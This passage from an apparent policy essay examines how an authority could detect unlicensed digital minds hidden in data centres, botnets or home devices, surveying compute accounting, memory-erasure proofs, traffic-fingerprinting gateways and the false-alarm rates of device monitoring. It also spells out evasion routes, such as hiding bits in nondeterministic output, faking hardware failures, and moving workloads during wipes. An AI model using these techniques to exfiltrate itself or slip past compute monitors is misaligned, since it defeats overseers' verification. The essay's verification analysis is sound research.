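Astral Codex Ten describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that each can inspect. The forecasters estimate that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the agreement, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the American government carries out the plan's policies well. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

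In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The hidden share would then be 200,000 to 2.8 million of these, enough to run the same number of digital minds at the low estimate of compute per mind, or 200 to 2,800 at the high estimate.

Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers have already moved 3% of the world's computing power is compatible with this range because it includes chips whose diversion investigators know about. The world's stock is also growing quickly, and the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 would be only 0.33% of a stock of 200 million.

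An agreement about dangerous AI can tolerate a leak of this size for a while. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters calculate that a secret project with so little computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A cap that protects digital minds can't tolerate the leak even briefly, because abuse can begin as soon as an owner starts the first hidden mind. The same percentage also allows more hidden minds as the lawful industry grows. By the low estimate, a 1% leak was enough to run about 220,000 minds at the end of 2025 and would be enough to run two million in the 2029 scenario.

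### Chips outside the registry

Chip accounting must start from an opening stock of the chips that already exist, and nobody has a complete list of them. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's total at the end of 2025, the total was about 22 million. An authority that located 98.5% of it would miss 330,000, enough to run 330,000 digital minds at the low estimate of computing power per mind, or 330 at the high estimate. Because those chips were never in the opening stock, the accounts could still balance every year afterwards, as Iraq's accounts of declared nuclear material did in the 1980s.

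An amnesty or a generous buy-back price would bring in some of the missing chips, but the rest would take a long time to wear out. If 5% broke each year, about 60% would still work after ten years. Meanwhile, better software could let each chip run more minds. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. At that rate, a chip that can run one low-estimate mind today could run nine in two years, if its memory allowed.

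The registry would also omit ordinary server processors unless lawmakers defined accelerators very broadly. If each processor performs 10^13 operations a second and draws 300 W, 100 of them could run a low-estimate mind, but they would use 30 kW instead of 1 kW. That makes them a poor choice for hiding a large population, but they might suit someone who wanted to run a big mind slowly. A hundred servers with one processor and 1 TB of memory each could hold the synapses of a high-estimate mind and run it at about a thousandth of human speed, giving it almost nine hours of experience a year. Registering every server would make the registry much larger and still leave out consumer devices.

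A secret chip factory could bypass the registry, but the most advanced kind would need machines from ASML, the Dutch company that TSMC depends on. The MATCH Act, another bill that congressional leaders have agreed to put in the defence package, would restrict the sale and servicing of such equipment in China.

A violator might use older, slower chips. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, does 16-bit arithmetic about an eighth as fast as an H100, so eight of them could run a low-estimate mind. Suppose a secret factory processed 1,000 silicon wafers a month, which is small for the industry, and got 30 working V100-class chips from each. In a year it would make 360,000 chips, enough for 45,000 low-estimate minds or 45 high-estimate ones. But the factory would need clean rooms, very pure chemicals and hundreds of skilled workers, so it would be much easier to find than a single mind running on eight of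 its chips.

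## Declared data centres: showing that no capacity is left over

Even if every accelerator in a data centre is registered and in its place, the authority doesn't know what the chips are running. Some could be running unlicensed digital minds on spare capacity.

Researchers have studied a similar problem for AI treaties, in which rival governments would agree to rules for developing AI and each would want proof that the other was following them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper with several authors at the research institute RAND, divides the task into four checks. The verifier must establish that declared computations took place as described, that they obeyed the rules, that declared data centres did nothing else, and that nobody has undeclared data centres. A careful violator will target the weakest check, so the whole system catches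 violations only about as often as that check does.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence to make each check hard to defeat. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that tap the network cables, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying by governments.

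These methods are meant for large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. If digital minds need only as much computation as the low estimate, 5,000 H100s running them for three months would produce a total of 1,250 subjective years. The treaty designs deliberately exclude anything much smaller, because checking small computers would be intrusive and small violations are hard to tell from statistical noise. A cap that protects individual minds would have to cover this smaller-scale computing too.

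### Adding up the work

The main check for leftover capacity is *compute accounting*. The owner declares every job, and the verifier works out how much chip time those jobs should have taken. It then compares the result with the time the chips were actually running, which electricity meters on the servers can record. In one version of the method,

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

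A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it achieves on real work. Utilisation is well below 100% for most jobs, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Training runs for large AI models commonly reach about 50%, but Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90% across different kinds of work.

Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 H100s for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform up to 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, and the verifier expects a utilisation of 50%. If the owner declares jobs that total 1.27 × 10^26 operations, they explain

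1.27 × 10^26 / (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.5) ≈ 70.6 million chip-hours.

About 1.4 million chip-hours, or 2%, are left over, equal to 2,000 chips running all month. That is enough for 2,000 minds on the low estimate of the compute a mind needs, or two on the high estimate. But there may be no hidden minds, because the same gap would appear if utilisation had been 49% instead of 50%.

An uncertainty of 2% would already be good. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. A verifier could average out a regular daily variation, but not a wrong estimate of how efficiently the owner's software runs. If 2% is the standard error of the estimate, then with the same false-alarm and detection probabilities as in the power-line example, the smallest gap the verifier could reliably detect would be 2.93 × 2%, or about 5.9%. That is enough computing capacity for nearly 5,900 low-estimate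 minds.

These margins add up to a large amount of computing across the industry. The world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 2% of them could run 440,000 low-estimate minds. That is more than the 250,000 hidden voters in the election example, and they could run even if every chip were registered and every building were open to inspectors.

A skilled owner can hide more chips than the margin of error allows. If its engineers secretly make the declared jobs run 10% faster, the jobs need about 9% fewer chips, which frees 9,000 of the 100,000 while the accounts still balance. The verifier could guard against this by assuming a very high utilisation, but then honest owners with ordinary software would look like cheats. An owner who achieved 45% utilisation when the verifier expected 50% would have 10% of its chip-hours unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that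 the verifier could help these owners become more efficient, perhaps for a fee, since the owners would save on electricity.

Power readings also give some evidence, because a chip that does more work generally draws more power. But the energy per operation depends on the precision of the numbers, the amount of data the chip moves, its clock speed and its temperature. Training software also often repeats a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result, so extra operations can have an innocent explanation. The verifier could limit how much repetition it accepts, or check whether power rises and falls in the pattern that the declared job should produce. Baker and colleagues expect all these methods to have significant errors, and think they suit rules under which a small fraction of undeclared computing does little harm.

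Accounting should work much better for chips that the owner declares idle. If one of them draws hundreds of watts, the owner has to explain why, however busy the other chips are. An owner would therefore find it easier to hide minds among busy chips than on spare ones.

### Running a sample again

The sums are only valid if the declared jobs are real. An owner could claim the same job twice, or submit a program full of pointless calculations that the chips never carried out. So the verifier reruns randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on computers it trusts and checks that the results match.

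The number of random checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya calculates that if 3,000 random checks find no fault, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false. That may be enough for a treaty on AI. But if each of 100,000 chips has its own record, 0.1% is 100 false records, which could hide 100 low-estimate minds.

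Rerunning part of a licensed mind's work to check it means running the mind again, a problem that doesn't arise under AI treaties. If each of the 3,000 checks covered one minute at human speed, the verifier would create 50 hours of experience, and a mind that was in pain during the original minute would presumably be in pain during the check. Philosophers disagree about whether an exact repetition adds any experience. An authority that thought it did would have to license its own inspectors to run minds, or keep the samples very short.

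Verification also has to allow for lawful work unrelated to AI. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners could move these jobs to ordinary processors, or that verifiers could re-run samples of simulations much as they would for AI. Implausible claims would also attract questions, such as an AI company saying it had spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

### Leaving no room in memory

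Faster software frees processing time, but not necessarily memory. A hidden mind needs both, and an emulated brain needs about 100 terabytes (TB) of memory even at one byte per synapse. If the owner can prove that all the memory in a data centre is full of something else, there is no room to run an emulation there.

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) showed how a small device, such as a wireless sensor, could prove that it had erased its memory. The aim was to remove viruses. The verifier sends the device random data exactly as large as its whole memory, and the device stores the data and sends it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that kept even one byte of its old contents would not have room for all of it. If all the data comes back correctly, the old contents are gone.

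Returning all the data is slow, so in a better version the device returns only a short fingerprint calculated from it. With an ordinary fingerprint, the device could cheat by calculating it as the data arrived and discarding each part after using it. Perito and Tsudik prevent this by making the fingerprint depend on a key, which is the last few bits of the random data. The device can't start calculating until all the data has arrived, so it has to store all of it. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, receiving the data took about 59 seconds and calculating the fastest fingerprint took another 28.

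The proof holds only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has, nobody has altered its hardware, and no other machine helps it during the test. The last condition is hard to meet in a data centre, where thousands of chips share a fast network. The operator could move a hidden mind to a neighbouring chip before the test and move it back afterwards. To counter this, the verifier could fill the memory of every machine at once, disconnect the machine it is testing, or time the answers. According to Cankaya, reading a server's own memory takes around 100 billionths of a second, while fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000 billionths. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can detect this difference in practice.

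Later methods relax some of these conditions but have other drawbacks. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven of them on three small devices and found that none was best in every setting. An early method with a formal proof of security takes time that grows with the square of the memory, and an H100 has about 180,000 times as much memory as the largest device tested. A faster method guarantees erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. Methods published in 2024 have formal proofs and guard against outside help by timing a series of quick exchanges. In one example, they guarantee that a device has erased 90% of 8 kilobytes, with at most a one in a thousand chance that cheating goes undetected.

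A computer can also use a "proof of space" to show that it has set aside a certain amount of storage. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) explains that such proofs are a poor substitute because an honest computer needs considerably more memory than it can prove is full, and the verifier learns nothing about the rest.

How much could be hidden in that remainder depends on its size. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example have a total of 8,000 TB of fast memory. If a proof left 1% of it unchecked, the gap would be 80 TB, which is too small for one 100 TB emulation. A 10% gap would hold eight. Memory proofs are far less useful against low-estimate minds, since 80 TB is enough for 1,000 minds of 80 GB each. The proofs also have to cover ordinary memory and disks, where an owner might keep a mind that runs very slowly.

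The test takes much longer if it includes disks, which are slow to write to. In *Memory Wipes*, a post from the engineering firm Amodo Design, samdorey reports that wiping a GB200, one of Nvidia's newer AI systems, takes about 24 hours with its disks. The estimate for one tray of the system without disks is about 43 minutes. A daily 43-minute wipe would take up 3% of computing time, and a monthly wipe that includes the disks would take up slightly more.

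A wipe only proves what was in the memory at one moment. An owner who kept a copy of the erased data outside the building could reload it within minutes. The verifier therefore also needs to know what enters the data centre afterwards.

### Recording everything that goes in and out

If a data centre starts empty and the verifier has a record of all incoming data, a 100 TB emulation can't return without leaving a large entry in the record. This would be a kind of material accountancy for information, with an opening stock of zero and known receipts, though the comparison is an inference. An owner could still evade this check by disguising a mind as a customer's encrypted backup, or by training an AI system with morally relevant interests from scratch inside the building.

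*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that could make such a record. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through it. The gateway calculates a fingerprint of all the data passing through and sends the verifier only the fingerprints, while the owner keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility. If the owner has changed even one bit, the fingerprint no longer matches. Computers in the facility then repeat the declared job and check that it produces the recorded output.

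Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A simple glass splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the owner can confirm that only fingerprints are leaving. The gateway also overwrites unused parts of each message's address label and releases messages on a fixed schedule, because an owner could otherwise hide a coded message in the unused parts or the timing.

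Hidden information is harder to remove from the declared output itself. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* estimates how much the output could carry from how predictable it is. If repeating the declared job predicts every word with certainty, the choice of words cannot carry a secret. If it gives the actual word a probability of p, the word has about log₂(1/p) bits of unexplained information. At a probability of 93%, that is about 0.1 bits.

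Repeating an AI job doesn't always give exactly the same answer, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could use this variation to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token, the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out an 80-gigabyte stored copy in under five hours or a 100-terabyte emulation in about 230 days. These figures assume the worst case, in which the owner controls all the output and the chips are never idle. Making jobs exactly repeatable would nearly eliminate this leak, but the owner could still send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures at chosen moments.

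### A mind that sends nothing out

A treaty on AI could achieve most of its purpose by stopping results from leaving the data centre, since a secret AI project is of little use if nobody outside can benefit from it. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway does not directly prevent secret computation. How well it would enforce a cap on digital minds has to be inferred, and depends on what the cap is for.

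Suppose the cap is meant to protect wages, and a hidden worker writes 2,000 words a day, which is about 100,000 bits without compression. A leak of 40 million bits a second would carry the work of more than 30 million such workers, but a leak of 1,000 bits a day would be too small for even one. If engineers can close the larger leak, an owner will have almost no way to sell what hidden minds write.

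Hidden voters, by contrast, have nothing to send until the owner reveals them. At that point the owner wants publicity and can invite the inspectors in. The traffic records might then help a court establish that the minds were unlicensed, which would matter if the law denied unlicensed minds a vote.

The gateway does very little to prevent private cruelty. Someone could load a mind once and torment it for years without any message leaving the building. An owner who wanted news of it would need very few bits, and the 1,000 bits a day from faked failures are enough for about 125 characters of text.

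If the aim is to protect the minds, incoming data matters more than outgoing data. Cankaya and colleagues record incoming data, but they do not limit what an owner could hide in it, because customers can send almost anything. They leave that problem to later work. They also plan to describe taps on the cables inside the data centre. These could help to find a high-estimate mind, because its 1,000 or so chips would have to exchange signals constantly. A low-estimate mind on a single chip might never use those cables.

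### Encrypted homes and forgetting inspectors

Some of the work in a lawful data centre will be encrypted. Several makers of AI chips offer a feature called Confidential Computing, which is supposed to keep a customer's data secret even from the data centre's owner. Banning the feature would make inspection easier, but it would also remove a protection that licensed minds badly need, because whoever controls an unprotected computer can read, copy and alter any mind that runs on it.

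Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a stronger protection in a 2021 blog post, *Secure homes for digital people*. A digital person would live inside a scrambled program that also contained their surroundings. The hardware's owner could run the program but could not understand it well enough to extract the person or change how they lived. The method relies on cryptographic obfuscation, which is still far too slow for anything as large as a mind.

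From outside, a secure home would look the same as a torture chamber that used the same encryption, so the authority would need to know which program was inside before the owner started it. Baker and colleagues describe how a chip could sign a certificate identifying its program, which an authority could use to recognise approved homes without looking into them. But these features have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of the technology.

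A certificate for one home also does not show how many copies are running. Scrambling a program does not stop its owner from starting it twice, or from restarting it from an earlier point in the person's life. A home could be designed to halt unless it received a fresh licence from the authority every hour, so that a second copy would soon stop. That would protect only minds whose makers had put them in such homes.

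Bostrom and Shulman's idea of an inspector that reports and then forgets would let the authority look inside without learning private details. Cankaya's design for an auditing room comes close to this. The room is inside the owner's data centre but cut off from all other networks. It holds three small groups of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same confidential data, and nothing leaves the room unless their answers agree. Cankaya also points to *Agentic Witnessing*, a protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer conveys at most two bits, so 1,000 questions would reveal at most 2,000 bits about a mind of many gigabytes. Afterwards the owner could wipe the room's computers with Perito and Tsudik's method to be sure the inspector had forgotten.

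Such an inspector could easily check whether a program matched an approved file. It would struggle to judge an unfamiliar program, because nobody has a reliable test for whether software can suffer. An inspector clever enough to make that judgement might have interests of its own, and deleting it after every visit could then be the kind of wrong the authority was set up to prevent.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need for an inspector, because they let an owner prove mathematically that a particular program produced a result without revealing the confidential data behind it. They are still very slow. In a test that Cankaya cites, one Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. Processing those tokens takes about 5 × 10^13 operations, so at the same rate, proving one second of a low-estimate mind's activity would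 take about four hours. A proof of what one program did would also not show what else the chips had been running.

### What engineers have built

No one has put these parts together into a working system. The table shows how far each had got.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Formulas and a list of open problems, from Baker and colleagues | Measured error rates on a real data centre |
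| Exact repetition of AI jobs | Cankaya's emulator, which reproduces one small language model bit for bit | Enough speed for routine checks |
| Proofs of erasure | Tests on small devices, and first experiments with Nvidia's H200 chips | A test on a whole networked data centre whose owner tries to cheat |
| Traffic gateway | Separate components, such as equipment that removes hidden messages from fast network links | The complete device |
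| AI inspectors | A demonstration that told training from ordinary use by readings such as power and temperature | Resistance to deception, and any way to recognise a mind |

Testing by deliberate attack is among the least developed parts of the field, according to an assessment by Amodo cited in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The paper describes an 18-month project in which one team builds a verification system and another tries to break it.

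A similar project could measure how many minds a declared data centre might hide, without creating any. The attacking team would write harmless programs that needed as much memory and processing as a low-estimate mind, and try to run them unnoticed among ordinary jobs. If the team hid 500 of them on 100,000 chips for a month, an authority would know that its real margin was at least 0.5%, even if the formulas predicted less.

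## Volunteer computing and botnets: minds spread over many small devices

Wiping memory and recording traffic might be enough to police a data centre, but billions of laptops, phones and games consoles are in private hands. A violator could spread hidden minds over these devices, with or without their owners' consent. People have already built large networks with consent (volunteer computing) and without it (botnets), though not to run minds.

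### What willing owners can pool

Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move, has run on volunteers' computers since 2000. When it turned to the coronavirus in 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021). The paper conservatively estimates the project's peak speed at 1.01 exaFLOPS, or about 10^18 operations a second, which was five times the peak of Summit, then the fastest conventional supercomputer. At the time, it was using about 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million processor cores.

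In theory, that could run 1,000 low-estimate minds or one high-estimate mind. But even if the graphics chips did all the computing, each averaged only 3.6 × 10^12 operations a second, so one low-estimate mind would have needed about 280 of them.

Folding@home doesn't need its machines to cooperate that closely, because its researchers divide each problem into small simulations that don't depend on one another. A volunteer's computer contacts the project's servers when it starts a simulation and when it finishes, tens of minutes to a few days later. If the volunteer switches the computer off, only that simulation is delayed. A brain doesn't divide this way, because each part constantly responds to the others. But such a network would be well suited to running a large number of whole minds, if each could fit on one device.

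Even the organisers could not measure their network exactly, because they protect volunteers' anonymity and people switch their machines on and off. An outside verifier would have even less information. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the peak as 2.43 exaFLOPS, more than twice the conservative figure.

### What criminals have taken without asking

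A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under a criminal's control. Avast's *Putting an end to Retadup* describes one that infected more than 850,000 Windows computers, mostly in Latin America, and usually used them to mine cryptocurrency. The computers had an average of 2.94 processor cores each, or about 2.5 million in total. If each core performed 2 × 10^10 operations a second (an assumed figure for ordinary machines of the time), the whole botnet could have done the arithmetic for 50 digital minds, using the low estimate of what a mind requires. Folding@home was about 20 times as fast with a similar number of devices, largely because its volunteers had also lent their graphics chips.

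Many victims could tell that something was wrong. The miner left their computers "severely handicapped", according to TechRadar's *French police take down global malware botnet*, and the five most popular YouTube videos on removing Retadup had more than 250,000 views in total. The security company Trend Micro published reports on the botnet in 2017 and 2018. But the antivirus company Avast began watching it closely only in March 2019, after its researchers became curious about an unusually well-hidden miner. More than 85% of the infected computers had no third-party antivirus software, so most victims were not customers of a company that might have warned them.

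A few servers, mostly in France, controlled the machines infected with Retadup. In July 2019 the French police replaced one of these servers with their own, which made the malware delete itself, and the FBI took down the servers in the United States. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gives much the same account.

The operators of another mining botnet, Smominru, had mined about 8,900 coins of the currency Monero, worth at least $2.8 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 500,000 Windows Machines Infected with Monero Mining Software*. Researchers first estimated the botnet's size from the mining power linked to its payment address. They then redirected the infected machines' connections to their own server, a technique called sinkholing, and counted more than 526,000 computers, most of them probably servers. Proofpoint also asked a mining pool, which combines many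 miners' work and pays them, to ban the address, according to its *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators*.

Sality, which was not a mining botnet, survived much longer. It ran from 2003 or earlier until American and European authorities disrupted it on 31 August 2026. Its machines passed messages directly to each other, so there was no central server to replace (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). The security company CrowdStrike called the operation the most complex botnet takeover it had ever carried out. At its peak, Sality gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

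All three botnets had to communicate, and defenders used those communications to disrupt them. Miners also had to collect their earnings. Someone who put whole minds on hijacked computers just to be cruel might need neither messages nor payments, so a sinkhole would have no traffic to redirect. This assumes that each mind fits on one hijacked device, but the low-estimate mind does not yet fit.

### One brain across the internet

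A mind too big for one device has to be split, and its parts then have to wait for each other. Signals take time to cross a real brain too, so some delay does no harm. Suppose a signal takes a time b to travel between two brain regions, and a message takes a time n to travel between the machines that emulate them. Each machine can safely compute the next b of simulated time before it needs news from the other, but that news takes at least n to arrive. The emulation must therefore run slower than a human brain by a factor of at least

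n / b.

Signals between distant brain regions take perhaps 10 milliseconds (ms), and a message between homes in different cities takes perhaps 40 ms, though both are assumed round numbers. With these figures, an emulation split only between distant brain regions could run at up to a quarter of human speed.

But home machines are too small for such a neat division. At one byte per synapse, an emulated brain needs 100 terabytes, which would fill 6,250 machines with 16 gigabytes (GB) of graphics memory each. Cutting a brain into that many pieces means cutting through local tissue, where a signal may take only 1 ms to travel between neighbouring neurons. The emulation would then run at least 40 times slower. Servers in the same data centre can reach each other in one or two thousandths of a millisecond, so this limit hardly matters there.

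The parts also have a lot to send. Each machine would hold about 14 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Suppose each neuron fires once a second and its signal has to reach ten other machines. Identifying one neuron among 14 million takes 24 bits, so each machine has to send

14,000,000 × 10 × 24 ≈ 3.4 billion bits a second.

Epoch AI puts a typical home's upload speed at about 60 million bits a second (60 Mbps). At that speed, the emulation would run 56 times slower than real time, so the mind would experience about six and a half days a year. Bandwidth is therefore a tighter limit than delay in this example. Faster fibre connections or better compression would help, but delay would still slow the emulation 40-fold unless the machines were close together.

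Home computers also go offline. Even if each were available 99% of the time, the chance that all 6,250 were available at once would be practically zero. With three copies of every part on separate machines, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one copy of every part was available, but each mind would then need 18,750 machines. A network of 280,000 machines, as many as Folding@home had graphics chips at its peak, would hold only about 15 such minds, so renting a warehouse and smuggling in accelerators looks like a better way to run hidden minds.

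### How far distributed AI has got

An AI system may be easier to spread across many devices, and developers have spent years making that practical. Machines that train a model together ordinarily have to combine what they have learned after every step. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each machine train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before they combine results. Epoch AI reports that cutting communication 500-fold this way reduces performance only slightly, though the loss grows with the number of machines.

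In a later version, Streaming DiLoCo, the machines share the model one part at a time and keep training while they do so. They also round the shared results to four bits. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 398* that this cuts the bandwidth needed for ordinary training about a hundredfold. He imagines "a thousand different minds being grown", each spread across a thousand or more computers and undetected by monitoring systems.

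Training over the internet is still far from that picture. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run as of March 2026, which produced a language model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). The model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, at upload speeds of no more than 110 Mbps. At most 20 contributors took part in any round, and each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. Eight B200s are roughly 18 H100-equivalents, slightly above the size at which the draft treaty on superintelligence would make owners declare a cluster.

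At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the leading models. Internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, but Epoch AI still thought it unlikely that they would catch up this decade. The main obstacle was assembling enough computers rather than connecting them.

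Home devices are further behind. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested a successor to DiLoCo at home-like speeds of 100 to 200 Mbps, but on a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, since every device must hold the whole model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents Google's own successor, which is meant to make large training runs more resilient. Google and Meta have little reason to train over home connections, because they can build efficient data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) therefore distinguishes large companies that link their own distant sites from communities that train models together over the internet.

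None of these training methods would make a brain split across many devices run faster. They work because each participant has a complete copy of the model and can learn usefully from slightly outdated results, whereas neurons need each other's signals immediately. Low-communication training could, however, create new minds. If an AI system trained this way had morally relevant interests, its makers could produce the stored copy without any large data centre and then let anyone download it, as the makers of Covenant-72B do with their model.

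*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the largest training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. It also reports the sceptic Mueller's argument that computing for AI is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling all distributed computing. This argument is close to right for minds that fit on a laptop, but too pessimistic for large emulations because they run so badly over the internet.

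Running a trained AI model across several home computers is more practical than splitting an emulated brain across them. One machine holds the first few layers of the model and passes its results to the machine holding the next few, and so on. Hobbyists are trying this on a small scale. In September 2026, *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised* (Belshaw and Watson, 2026) announced a plan to run one model across the personal computers of a roomful of people.

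At two bytes per parameter, Covenant-72B needs 144 GB, so it would fit on a chain of ten machines with 16 GB each. For every token, each machine passes on 8,192 numbers, or about 131,000 bits, which takes 2 ms to send at 60 Mbps. With 40 ms of travel time per step, ten steps take about 420 ms, so the network limits the model to about 2.4 tokens a second, a little slower than people talk. The machines could work on other instances while waiting, so the delay limits how fast each instance runs much more than how many can run.

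No one has shown that Covenant-72B has interests that matter, but an AI mind with the same layered structure would face the same delays. The table compares it with an emulation and with a small mind that fits on one machine.

| | Home machines needed | Speed limit from the network | Upload from each machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mind on one machine | 1 | None | None |
| AI mind the size of Covenant-72B | 10 | 2.4 tokens a second | 0.3 Mbps |
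| Emulated brain | 6,250, or 18,750 with spares | 1/56 of human speed | 60 Mbps |

A home machine with a tenth of an H100's speed could run the low-estimate mind if the mind became ten times more efficient and its memory requirement shrank from 80 GB to 16 GB. The violator would then have no reason to split the mind across devices. If chips and algorithms keep improving as fast as they have recently, the tenfold efficiency gain would take less than two years.

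### What would still show

Network traffic is the best clue that a brain is being run across many home machines. At 60 Mbps, each machine would upload about 650 GB a day and keep exchanging data with many other homes. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious transfer patterns to find distributed training, but concedes that competent adversaries might evade detection. A chain of home machines running an AI mind would be much harder to spot, since its 0.3 Mbps of traffic is less than a video call uses.

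Another option is to limit the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could answer users in text but could not take part efficiently in a larger training run. The same limit would stop an owner from spreading an emulation over several groups, but it would not stop 128 minds from running inside one group if each needed only as much computing power as the low estimates suggest.

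Without traffic, the remaining clues are on the device. Retadup slowed its victims' computers because mining pays better the more processing power it uses. A hidden mind could use less. In the split-brain example, slow connections would limit each machine to about 3% of its processing power (assuming it can do 10^14 operations a second), although the mind would fill all of the machine's graphics memory. A mind would be easier to notice on a phone. If it drew 5 W, it would drain a 15 watt-hour battery in three hours, so the violator would probably run it only while the phone was charging.

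Whether the device's owner has agreed to host a mind matters more than any of these clues. The owner of a hijacked computer wants it fixed, and so do antivirus companies, so security software may be quite good at finding minds there. It would do little against an owner who runs one at home on purpose, because that owner would ignore the slowdown and switch the software off.

### Five million false alarms a day

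Suppose an authority monitors everyone's devices. Five billion of them could run a small mind, and 10,000 do. Software on every device checks it once a day, recognises 99% of minds and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent devices. These numbers are all assumptions. On the first day the software finds 9,900 minds and raises about five million false alarms, so only one alarm in 506 is real. For half the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than two innocent devices in a million.

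Repeating the check makes matters worse. If errors on different days were independent, an innocent device's chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be

1 − 0.999^365 ≈ 31%,

which comes to about 1.5 billion devices. In practice the errors would repeat, and the same people would come under suspicion again and again. Visiting them all would be even less practical than the random home inspections considered earlier.

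Combining clues may not solve the problem, because one innocent activity can trigger several of them at once. Suppose the software raises an alarm only if a device's memory use, power use and temperature all look suspicious, and each test catches 90% of minds and wrongly flags 1% of innocent devices. If the errors were independent, the three tests together would find 7,290 minds with only 5,000 false alarms. But a demanding video game fills the memory, draws power and heats the device all at the same time. If one innocent device in 1,000 is doing heavy work of this kind when the software checks, there will again be five million false alarms.

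An AI assistant that runs on the owner's device would be the hardest case, since it might differ from a hidden mind only in whether it has interests that matter. The software would have to identify the program itself, perhaps by checking it against a list of approved ones. That would require inspecting the contents of every private computer, and someone willing to host a hidden mind could still use an old machine without the software.

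Sending each alarm to the device's owner instead of the police would take fewer resources. The owner could check what is running and dismiss a false alarm in a minute, and the owner of a hijacked machine would learn that something is wrong. This wouldn't catch owners who willingly host minds, but it would make it riskier to hide minds on other people's computers.

If investigators found a botnet full of minds, they could not shut it down the way the French police shut down Retadup, by making the software delete itself, because that would delete the minds too. They would first have to pause each instance and save its state. If a mind were split across several machines, they would have to save every part at the same simulated moment. If they just cut the connections, as in the operation against Sality, they might be left with thousands of fragments of minds on computers that their owners were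 about to switch off.

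## The Soviet biological weapons programme: secrets that only people reveal

If software cannot distinguish a hidden digital mind from a video game, an authority may have to rely on people who know about the mind. Western governments faced a similar problem with the Soviet Union's biological weapons. A laboratory that grows plague bacteria for weapons looks much like one that develops vaccines, and outsiders learned the scale of the programme only when two of its senior scientists defected.

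### Weapons work under civilian cover

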